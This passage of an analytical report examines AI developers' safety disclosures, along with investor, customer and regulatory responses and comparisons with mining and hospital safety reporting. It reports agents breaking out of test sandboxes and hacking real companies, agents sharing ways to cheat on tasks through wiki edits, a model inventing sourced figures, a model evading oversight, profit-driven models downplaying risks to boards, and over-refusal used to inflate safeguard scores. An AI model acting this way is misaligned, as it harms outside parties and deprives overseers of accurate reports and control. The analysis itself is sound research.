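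Google said that its case hadn't warranted public disclosure because the model did no damage and stopped each time it detected that it had entered a real system. The company didn't regard the behaviour as misalignment, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities, who were best placed to act on the information.

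Google's reasons are partly convincing, since Anthropic's incidents were more serious. In four of Anthropic's test runs, the model recognised that the target was real and carried on, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. But Google alone decided that its incidents were harmless. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by September Google was one of the few large developers that hadn't disclosed a lapse of this type. Anyone who judged developers by their admitted incidents in August would have ranked Google above Anthropic because Anthropic had been more open.

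Less is known about Meta's timing. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in late August that Meta had disclosed a case of its own since the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* counted Meta among the developers that reported incidents months after they happened. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. If Meta first learned of its case then, it disclosed it within about a month, sooner than Google did.

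### The wiki that OpenAI treated as research

From mid-May 2026, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, where they shared ways to cheat on their tasks. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Stan's *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026) reported that two outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the open web. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

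OpenAI said it had usually treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in documents such as system cards. It said it had considered the wiki similar to examples it had already shared, but that its practices needed to expand. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement.

Stan criticizes OpenAI for publishing categories of risk while withholding instances of them. A reader of an OpenAI system card might have known that agents sometimes used the internet in unintended ways, but wouldn't have guessed that agents were making hundreds of edits a day to somebody else's website. Still, the episode did little measurable harm, and no reporting rule clearly covered it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the incident doesn't fit neatly into the European reporting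 code that OpenAI had signed.

On 16 September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six incident reports. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported. In one incident, a model failed to find some earnings figures, invented them and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. OpenAI warned that the reports don't show how often such incidents happen, so nobody can use them to compare its models with a competitor's.

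The framework sets a target of six business days for publishing a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, including some where OpenAI may have to notify outsiders, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The targets make it harder to hold back bad news, because OpenAI set them before it knew what the news would be, but they help least with serious cases. If the target of 12 business days had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, but the breach would more likely have been treated as a case with no deadline.

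### Bad news that developers volunteered

No outsider appears to have been about to force the admissions in Anthropic's July report. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular should have been able to prevent the incidents or make them less likely, for instance by checking for internet access beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran. It also reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which led to a break-in. With the total, readers can tell whether Anthropic found few break-ins because they were rare or because it checked few runs.

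Staying silent would have been risky for Anthropic, however. Irregular knew about the incidents, and journalists found the similar Google case within two months. Anthropic was also preparing its prospectus, and investors could have sued if it left out a material breach. It would probably have had to tell investors by October anyway, but it chose to disclose earlier and in much more detail.

Anthropic also benefited somewhat from speaking first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing. Anthropic ended its report with four differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. The comparison may be accurate, but Anthropic made it, and all four differences were in its favour. One was that its newest model had stopped after realising that its target was real, though the company had cautioned earlier in the report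 that three incidents were too few to show that newer models behave better.

OpenAI also disclosed that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight, and that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Modern models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI had promised to examine this reasoning more closely after the Hugging Face breach, so it was admitting that one of its remedies had become less reliable. That admission seems unlikely to please customers or investors. The finding meets the bad-news test better than most figures in system cards do, although OpenAI had still said nothing about the wiki when it published the finding.

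The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more ambiguous. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up sales while its revenue was behind target, so the decision is good evidence that a safety result can change what managers do. It is weaker evidence of openness, because the public learned of the decision from a newspaper, without the scores needed to check how far the model fell short or whether a later version fixed the problem.

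### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer can also change what a result means after readers have come to rely on it. Anthropic's safety framework originally committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

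Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a pause by one careful company wouldn't stop the others. Less careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The company replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It published the August 2026 risk report under the new policy.

Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when competitors are close, because that is when a company will be tempted to continue. A company with a long lead can easily wait and hardly needs to promise it. They also object that Anthropic had earned trust with the original pledge and withdrew the pledge as the danger it covered came nearer. On this view, the public learns more from the risk reports about risks that Anthropic is now freer to take.

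Both sides can be right about the race. A safety score above a threshold used to imply that Anthropic would take a particular action, and now implies that managers will weigh the score against other things. Anthropic made the change openly, so readers can compare the two versions. The company later delayed training its next models by at least six weeks, which shows that it can slow down without a pledge, but outsiders couldn't have predicted that delay from any published score.

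### What employees can say

A company takes a bigger risk by withholding results when employees who know about them are free to talk. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would give up that much to make a complaint they didn't believe, so his refusal made his later warnings more credible. Outsiders could learn nothing from the silence of those who had signed, because they would have stayed silent whether or not they had concerns.

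Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause about shares and had not known of it, and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares. OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its exit agreements had also barred criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

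By 2026 some employees were speaking bluntly. Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the risk of human extinction while leading a safety team at Anthropic, and another Anthropic employee resigned that September to warn the public about the danger. Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag an incident and ask for it to be disclosed, though the company's safety and alignment staff decide what to do about it. Whistleblower laws also protect some reports. But an employee with $1.5 million in OpenAI shares, roughly the average award, still has a financial reason to avoid damaging the company, even if no contract forbids it.

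### Silence that leaves no case

The known cases can't show how often developers withhold bad results. In a hypothetical industry with 20 incidents a year, developers report four and hide 16, and outsiders discover two of the hidden ones. The public then knows about six incidents, so developers appear to disclose two-thirds of their incidents when they disclose only one-fifth.

The hidden incidents that outsiders do find are also unusual. The agents on the German wiki left thousands of public edits, and Irregular knew about the Google case because it had run the test. Every incident in the table involved another organisation's systems, so somebody outside the developer had a chance to notice. If a model failed a test on the developer's own computers and the developer never released it, outsiders would hear about the failure only if the company or one of its employees chose to tell them.

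## Experiments and surveys on how readers use what is disclosed

Outsiders who never hear about a failed test can still protect themselves by assuming the worst about missing results. It is hard to check whether they do this with real AI developers, because nobody outside a company knows what it has withheld. This is easier to check in a laboratory experiment, where the researcher knows what was withheld.

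### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in pairs. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or send a blank message, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess, whatever the number was.

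Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they got a blank. Fully sceptical receivers would have guessed 1 for every blank, so a sender with a 2 or more would always have shown it.

Senders had good reason to withhold low numbers. If they hide every 1 and 2 and show the rest, the hidden numbers average 1.5. But if receivers guess 2.2 when they see no number, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. When Jin and colleagues asked senders how they expected receivers to respond, the senders' expectations were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld.

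Receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. Most readers of system cards also lack feedback, since they seldom find out what a developer left out. Their task is harder too, because the receivers could see that a number was missing, while someone reading a 124-page system card first has to notice that a test isn't there. But unlike the receivers, they can learn about gaps from journalists and specialists, as happened when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

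### Choosing among AI systems of hidden quality

More often, readers get only some of the relevant figures. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people cope with this. The researchers recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions each: ten on whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, 15%. Each correct answer earned £0.10.

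Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, as if from a benchmark, but a third of the lemons also scored high. A last group of 30 received full disclosure: the accuracy score and a rating of the data behind each system, which together identified the good systems with certainty. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, but always nine for the full-disclosure group.

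In the table, the two middle columns follow from the set-up, and the last converts the participants' earnings into correct answers.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a system picked at random is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra correct answers out of ten for participants who saw the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

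The scores helped people choose better systems but did not significantly change how often they relied on AI. With nine lemons, even a high-scoring system was right only 34% of the time, while Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Participants would therefore have done best to ignore the AI systems, yet those without full disclosure still delegated about a third of their decisions to them.

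Full disclosure added about three correct answers out of ten compared with no disclosure. Even then, participants used the AI systems for only 58% of decisions, although they could see which one was good. Always using the good one would have given them about five more correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

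A single published score therefore becomes less useful as more bad products can achieve it, and is nearly useless when many can. A customer comparing AI developers doesn't know how many bad products could achieve a given score. Readers also had an easier task in the experiment than they do in the real market, because the researchers chose the score and showed it for every system, whereas a developer can choose the score that makes its own system look best.

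The labels described accuracy, not safety, and a wrong choice cost the participant a few pence. People may give less attention to a figure about harm to somebody else. Neither experiment used a real system card, so the results show how people handle missing and partial information, but not whether safety documents make them trust a model or pay more for it.

### When an AI model decides what the board hears

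When a company uses AI models to summarise internal reports, those models have some control over what its directors learn. Eric So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested how a profit goal affects what such a model reports. He had eight models from eight companies play a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one document, rated the severity of the concern in it and indicated whether the board needed to know.

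Each of the three documents included a reassuring explanation from an in-house expert. One reported that workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. Another described a cluster of near misses on the third shift, and the last described a product whose eye-irritation score fell exactly on the boundary between two hazard classes.

One version gave the models no objective. A second told them that their primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that they would be judged both on not escalating routine matters and on not missing material risks. A third also listed the costs of each kind of error. Fifty runs of every combination made 3,600 trials.

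| Instruction | Trials in which the model recommended telling the board |
|---|---|
| No objective | 74.4% |
| Maximise profitability | 60.5% |
| Maximise profitability, with the costs of both errors listed | 66.0% |

The profit instruction also raised the share of answers that simply accepted the expert's reassurance by 6.8 percentage points. The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning. But under the profit instruction, they used financial arguments to dismiss it more often (36.1% of cases, up from 24.2%) and rated the same facts as less severe.

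Suppose a company has 100 borderline concerns. At these rates, about 74 would reach the board without the profit instruction and about 60 with it. If two models screened each concern independently and both had to pass it on, the numbers would fall to 55 and 37. The directors could then approve a prospectus or risk report that omits a problem nobody decided to hide. Asking them to be honest wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know what was missing.

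The effect varied widely by model. Acceptance of the expert's view rose by 20.7 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but hardly changed for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen3. These are all old models now. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned longer, so newer models that reason more may be less susceptible.

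It is less clear that profit itself is the cause. In another follow-up, with four models, So removed the warning against needless escalation and varied the objective. Acceptance rose by 8.3 points for profit and 9.7 each for growth and efficiency, but only 0.6 for safety. He argues that a model merely obeying instructions would have become more cautious when told to pursue safety. However, a "stakeholder aligned" objective and one combining profit with safety each produced a rise of 6.4 points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Almost any general business goal may have a similar effect. If so, a public benefit corporation couldn't avoid the problem by telling its models to consider everyone's interests.

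The effect was also limited to doubtful cases. When the hazard was obvious, every model reported it to the board, whatever its instructions. The doubtful cases had no correct answer, so a lower rate of escalation isn't necessarily worse. A board that hears about every borderline concern may miss the serious ones. The company was fictional and each model saw a single document, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real companies give such instructions or how much their boards miss as a result.

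### What shareholders ask for

Shareholder proposals show what shareholders think is missing from a company's disclosures. Shareholders have rarely used them to ask for the figures in system cards. The 2025 resolutions at Alphabet and Microsoft concerned human rights and customers' misuse of the technology, and won 4.5% and over 26% of the vote respectively.

Investor Advocates for Social Justice reported that the investors who filed the Microsoft proposal for the December 2026 meeting held more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. One of them, a Catholic religious order, pointed to a vote at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. In that vote, 56% of investors other than insiders backed a human rights impact assessment.

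The Alphabet campaign provides some evidence that investors read what companies publish about AI, though in this case they were reacting to a policy change rather than a test result. In their April 2026 letter, shareholders said they had become more concerned after Alphabet removed restrictions on certain weapons and surveillance uses from its AI Principles in 2025, CNA reported. They asked whether Alphabet's government contracts allowed it to step in or cancel if the risks grew.

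Other investors are more worried about money. SOC Investment Group (2026) has filed a proposal for Amazon's 2027 meeting, asking the company to disclose its return on investments in data centres, its own AI models and AI labs. The group also wants to know how much revenue Amazon would need to match its returns of the past ten years. It says Amazon hasn't disclosed the revenue from its AI products. Although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, the group doesn't ask for any safety metric in the proposal.

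Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* argues that investors also need to know how companies oversee AI and what liabilities it creates. The organisation consulted investors for its draft reporting advice and describes system cards as one of several tools "aimed at different audiences".

Votes are an imperfect measure of what investors want. A few large fund managers hold many of the shares in these companies, and their support for social and environmental resolutions has fallen, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). A low vote may therefore reflect the fund managers' general policy more than their opinion of a company's disclosures.

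Small investors may soon find it harder to submit shareholder proposals. In September 2026 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed ending the agency's oversight of these proposals and leaving it to state officials. Microsoft agreed to keep its existing eligibility rules for another year at an activist's request, but other companies may not. Religious orders and small funds have led much of the shareholder pressure on AI, and they would probably lose the most.

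### What the public and customers say and do

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports on a survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026. The organisation, which studies how companies treat the public, found that 72% of respondents, and 78% of those who used AI every day, supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each model could be evaluated more carefully. Among all respondents, 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, as did 72% of daily users.

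These answers suggest that people care whether somebody tests the models, but they don't show that anyone reads the results. Nearly a quarter of those who favoured a pause named no specific concern for it to address, and a fifth of respondents weren't sure who should monitor AI safety. Most daily users wanted a slowdown, so their worries had not stopped them from using AI. The survey also ran online without a random sample, so it may not represent the country well.

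Just Capital counted what 1,002 of the largest US companies disclosed about AI in nine areas. Most of these companies use AI but don't develop frontier models.

| What companies disclosed | Share of the 1,002 companies |
|---|---|
| Nothing in any of the nine areas | 50% |
| That the board oversees AI | 26% |
| A policy that covers personal data or privacy | 23% |
| A policy that covers human oversight | 14% |
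| A policy on preventing harm, deception or manipulation | 10% |

Board oversight was all that 119 companies disclosed. It is one of the easiest things to disclose, since a company can say that its directors oversee AI without reporting anything they found.

Only Salesforce disclosed something in all nine areas. The count included Anthropic and OpenAI, so both had at least one gap. But the areas include staff training and investment in local communities, and a company could fall short on those and still publish excellent safety tests. Just Capital sells companies a service that compares their disclosures with those of their peers, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps.

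Business customers' purchases reveal more. Reuters (2026) cited data from Ramp, a corporate expenses company, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13% of businesses' AI spending and Anthropic's Claude Fable for about 8%. Reuters first reported these figures in September, weeks after OpenAI published its unflattering account of the Hugging Face breach. Customers may have read that account and decided that the problem didn't affect them, or cared more about price and performance. The spending data don't show which explanation is right, but there is no sign in them that the breach drove business customers away.

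Cost seems to matter a good deal to buyers. In a Capgemini study, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year, as spending on AI exceeded their budgets. Only about a fifth of the most popular open-weight models came with an acceptable-use policy, so buyers who switch to save money will often get less safety information.

Insurers have a more direct reason to study safety metrics, because they would pay for some of the accidents. Partnership on AI lists them among those who need better information from companies, but that is not strong evidence that they use the metrics. It would be strong evidence if an insurer charged a developer less after seeing a lower jailbreak rate.

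### What share prices can reveal

Anthropic planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78 each. Three weeks after its prospectus warned investors about the risks of AI, it sold about 19% more shares than planned, at $83 each. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, up 17%, while the main US indexes fell by more than 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

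The price can't show whether investors ignored the warnings. An investor who thought each share was worth $100 and took off $17 for the risks would pay $83, as would one who thought it was worth $83 and never read the risk factors. And if the banks had already allowed for the warnings when they set the price range, a price above it shows only that demand was stronger than they expected.

The share price also reflected many other reasons to buy, as well as reasons for caution. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. The shares also gave ordinary investors their first chance to put money into an AI developer that was not part of a larger company. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that investors were nervous about an AI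 bubble and a possible crackdown by Congress.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", taking as long as necessary to be confident that they were safe, Hindustan Times reported. The shares rose 17% from the offering price, but by the close they had fallen 13% from their opening price of $111.50. The rise could suggest that investors liked the promise, and the fall that they didn't. New shares often swing widely on their first day, though, so the promise may have had nothing to do with either movement.

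Researchers try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that expected movement from what happened on the day of the news:

unexplained return = actual return − (α + β × market return),

where β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market and α is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. They then check whether the unexplained part is larger than the share's ordinary daily fluctuations.

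Anthropic's delay to its next models would be an obvious event to study, since its shares rose 8% on 30 November, the day it announced the delay. If the market rose 1% that day, α was zero and β was 2, the expected rise would be 2%, leaving 6% unexplained. If the shares ordinarily fluctuated by about 4% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, an unexplained movement of 6% or more in either direction would occur by chance on roughly one day in seven. But nobody could estimate α and β reliably, because the shares had traded on only six earlier days. Investors may also have been responding to security improvements that Anthropic announced along with the delay.

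A long-listed company has enough price history, but the effect of safety news on its share price may be too small to detect. Microsoft was worth about $3.8 trillion in November, according to Gulf News, so an ordinary 1% movement changes its value by $38 billion. If investors expected a safety failure to cost the company $5 billion, its value would fall by about 0.13%, too little to distinguish from the effects of the day's other news.

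Investors find it easier to react to a figure when they already have a forecast for it. SOC Investment Group attributed a 7% fall in Amazon's shares after its third-quarter results to capital spending that exceeded analysts' estimates by nearly $19 billion. An investor who reads that a model misused outside credentials or files in 3.1% of tests has no comparable estimate, so they cannot easily tell whether the figure is good or bad news.

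### Who has acted on safety information

Managers and rival developers have been the most visible users of safety information. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of internal tests, and Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Specialist reviewers grade system cards and dispute their conclusions. Public officials have responded mainly to incidents, as when 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

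The evidence is much weaker for ordinary shareholders, business customers, insurers and the public. Some shareholders follow companies' AI policies, but shareholder votes, customer spending and share prices don't show whether anyone relied on a published test score. The participants who saw a simple accuracy figure for all ten systems used it to avoid bad ones. Few safety metrics let customers compare competing models this way, which may partly explain the weak evidence.

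## Evidence from industries that published safety figures earlier

AI developers have published safety metrics for only a few years, and nobody has yet measured whether readers' reactions make models safer. Mines, hospitals and factories have kept safety figures for much longer. In some of these industries, the rules on who saw the figures changed on a known date, so researchers could compare companies before and after the change.

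### Mine owners and a new set of readers

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded partly by adding disclosure requirements to the Dodd-Frank Act, that year's financial reform law. Mine owners registered with the SEC must include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports, including serious violations cited by government inspectors, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths. If an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger, the owner must also report the order on Form 8-K within four business days.

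All of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects the mines, had kept an online database since 2000 and usually posted results within a day. The law therefore changed who was likely to see the information but did not add to it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to report safety figures with mines whose owners didn't, from 2002 to 2013. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. If injuries fell by 10% in the first group and 4% in the second, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 6 percentage points. New equipment or stricter inspections would affect both groups, so their effects would largely cancel out.

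Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the reporting mines relative to the others. Serious injuries, meaning those that caused at least a week's absence, a permanent disability or death, fell by about 13%. But coal mines also produced 7.1% less per hour worked, equivalent to extra labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

Fewer citations could mean that inspectors had become more lenient. An earlier study found that restaurant hygiene inspectors gave more scores just above the cut-off for a grade once they knew customers would see the grades. At the mines, however, citations for minor violations also fell, even though owners didn't have to report those. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends before 2010 and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that followed another mining disaster and applied to every mine. Public anger after Upper Big Branch is therefore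 unlikely to explain the difference.

Investors may have been the readers who mattered. Before the law, an imminent danger order on the agency's website had no detectable effect on the owner's share price over five trading days. Once owners also had to file a Form 8-K, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market, and mutual funds sold some of their holdings. The share-price evidence is fairly weak, since several of the results pass only a lenient statistical test. But averaging over about 200 filings can reveal a fall too small to detect after a single announcement, and researchers could study AI developers the same way.

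The companies' own executives may also have been among the readers who mattered. The average owner had about 24 mines, which the agency's website often listed under the names of subsidiaries. The new reports grouped them under the parent company's name, and top managers had to certify the reports every quarter, so a chief executive could hardly claim not to know what they contained. Christensen and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from investors and how much from managers' embarrassment or closer attention. They also warned that the results might not apply to private companies, and that they couldn't say whether the safety gains justified the lost output.

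The study suggests that moving a figure from a system card to an annual report could change how managers at AI developers behave, even if specialists already know the figure. The mining rule also has no materiality threshold, so mine owners must report each serious citation even if it is too small to interest an investor. A similar rule for AI could cover figures such as Anthropic's spending on safety, which may be too small to matter to its shareholders.

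The main obstacle to applying the mining result to AI is that government inspectors wrote the citations, while AI developers run most of their own tests and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. If mine owners had inspected their own mines, the new rule would have given them a reason to find fewer violations.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

Hospital death rates show how people can influence the figures used to judge them. In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rates of each hospital's patients after coronary bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November of that year. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed. Surgeons could therefore improve their published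 rates by turning away patients who were sicker than the adjustment accounted for.

In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients need surgery. Of these, 80 are fairly healthy and 20 are very ill.

| | Operate on all 100 | Operate on the healthier 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the healthier 80 | 2 | 2 |
| Deaths among the sicker 20 | 3 | 5 (without surgery) |
| Published death rate after surgery | 5% | 2.5% |
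| Total deaths | 5 | 7 |

The hospital halves its published death rate by turning away the sickest patients, and two more people die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this pattern in records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Their main innovation was to follow everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack, about 1.8 million people, as well as those who had bypass surgery, because surgeons can choose only who is in the second group.

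The researchers measured illness by the cost of each patient's hospital care in the previous year. Among bypass patients, this cost fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania between 1990 and 1994 but barely changed in the rest of the country. Surgeons in the two states were therefore operating on healthier people, although heart attack patients there showed no similar decline relative to the rest of the country.

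The policy looked successful when only bypass patients were counted, because their death rate within a year of admission fell by about one percentage point relative to other states, much as earlier studies had found. Among all heart attack patients, there was no such improvement and weak evidence that deaths had risen. Sicker patients did worst, with the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rising by about two percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 9.4%. Healthier patients had more operations but gained little from them.

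One benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for good hospitals, began treating a larger share of the most severely ill heart attack patients. Dranove and colleagues cautioned that they had measured only the first few years. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might stop performing the operation and others might improve. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a later study by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better care when report cards were public.

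Dranove and colleagues suggested reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation, because hospitals have less control over who is in the first group. An AI developer could similarly report on every model it uses, including those that only its own staff use. Otherwise, a company's system cards could all look reassuring because they leave out a more dangerous model it keeps for internal work. Anthropic's risk reports partly address this by covering unreleased models.

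The same kind of selection can distort safeguard scores. A developer can raise the share of harmful requests its model refuses by making the model refuse anything doubtful, including questions from legitimate security researchers. Like the patients whom surgeons turned away, those researchers don't get help and aren't counted in the score. To see how often this happens, a reader would also need the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

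Hospitals had less control over their published figures than AI developers have. Surgeons could choose their patients, but they couldn't change what counted as a death or repeat an operation until the result improved. AI developers can choose the questions, the scoring rule and the number of attempts. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, changing the scoring rule alone greatly changed the result.

### Pressure to meet a forecast

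The mine and hospital studies concern the effects of publishing safety figures, but a company's financial figures can also affect safety if managers take risks to make them look better. Investors can punish small earnings shortfalls severely. eBay's shares once fell by 22% when its quarterly earnings were a penny below analysts' consensus.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied injuries at companies that exactly met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. Such companies are more likely than others to have strained to reach the target. The data covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual worksites, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings*. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reported that about one worker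 in 24 was injured at companies that just met their forecasts, compared with about one in 27 elsewhere. That is a difference of roughly 12%.

The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and cuts to spending that managers can easily postpone, which can include training and supervision. This doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, since a badly run company might both struggle to make money and neglect safety. But if bad management were the whole explanation, companies that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries, and they had fewer than companies that only just met theirs.

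CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) reports that the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, somebody made injuries more expensive or harder for managers to overlook.

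Analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, particularly where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. The two findings are compatible because analysts' forecasts can put pressure on managers, while analysts' questions make them more careful. For Anthropic, which analysts now cover, the effect may depend on whether they ask about safety as often as revenue.

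Unlisted companies also face financial pressure. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or were short of cash, and fell when they had more cash than expected. On that evidence, OpenAI's missed sales targets and difficulties in raising money could affect its safety work as much as a quarterly forecast would. Anthropic has far more cash, but it has also committed to enormous purchases of computing power.

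In AI, testing before a release is probably the work most exposed to this pressure. A developer that needs revenue from a new model by the end of a quarter could shorten its tests, and the system card might not show what it skipped. Unlike a worker's injury, which creates a record even if the company would prefer otherwise, a skipped test produces no bad result to record.

### Whether listing makes a company less careful

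If market pressure harms safety, companies should become safer when they leave the stock market. Researchers can check this by studying private equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and reorganises it.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied 244 listed US companies that went through buyouts between 1997 and 2007. It compared more than 13,000 of the companies' sites with similarly sized sites in the same industries. From four years before the buyout to four years after, annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1 per 100 employees relative to the comparison sites, or 11% to 15% of the earlier average. The fall began in the second year and lasted.

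Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations after buyouts, which suggests that the new owners prevented injuries rather than just recording fewer of them. Most of the job cuts came at sites where injuries were already rare, so the companies had not simply got rid of dangerous jobs.

It is less certain that leaving the stock market caused the improvement. Injuries fell most at companies with many analysts, with shareholders who traded often, or with accounts suggesting that managers had been boosting short-term profits. In a 2018 draft of the paper, the researchers linked the fall to relief from short-term market pressure. By 2020 they called any conclusion on this point speculative, because those companies may have differed in other ways too. Executives they interviewed said the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely.

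*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that coal mines became less safe under listed ownership, mostly where productivity rose the most. The decline was also concentrated where shareholders were likely to know much less than managers, and where the previous private owner had strong local ties. This fits Christensen and colleagues' finding that listed mine owners became safer once they had to report their safety records to investors. Listing may increase the pressure to produce, and better reporting may offset some of the harm.

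These results are a reason to worry about Anthropic's listing, but they don't show that OpenAI is safer for having stayed private. A private equity firm controls the company it buys and can demand any record. OpenAI's outside investors lack that control, and it isn't clear that they all see its safety results. The improvement after buyouts may have come more from having one well-informed owner than from being unlisted. Anthropic's founders can also outvote impatient shareholders, which the managers of most listed companies in these studies presumably couldn't do.

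Owners also had a financial reason to prevent injuries, because injured workers cost a company money. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher injury rates were worth substantially less. Misuse of an AI model mostly harms people outside the company, so even a well-informed owner has less reason to pay for prevention.

### BP's falling injury rate

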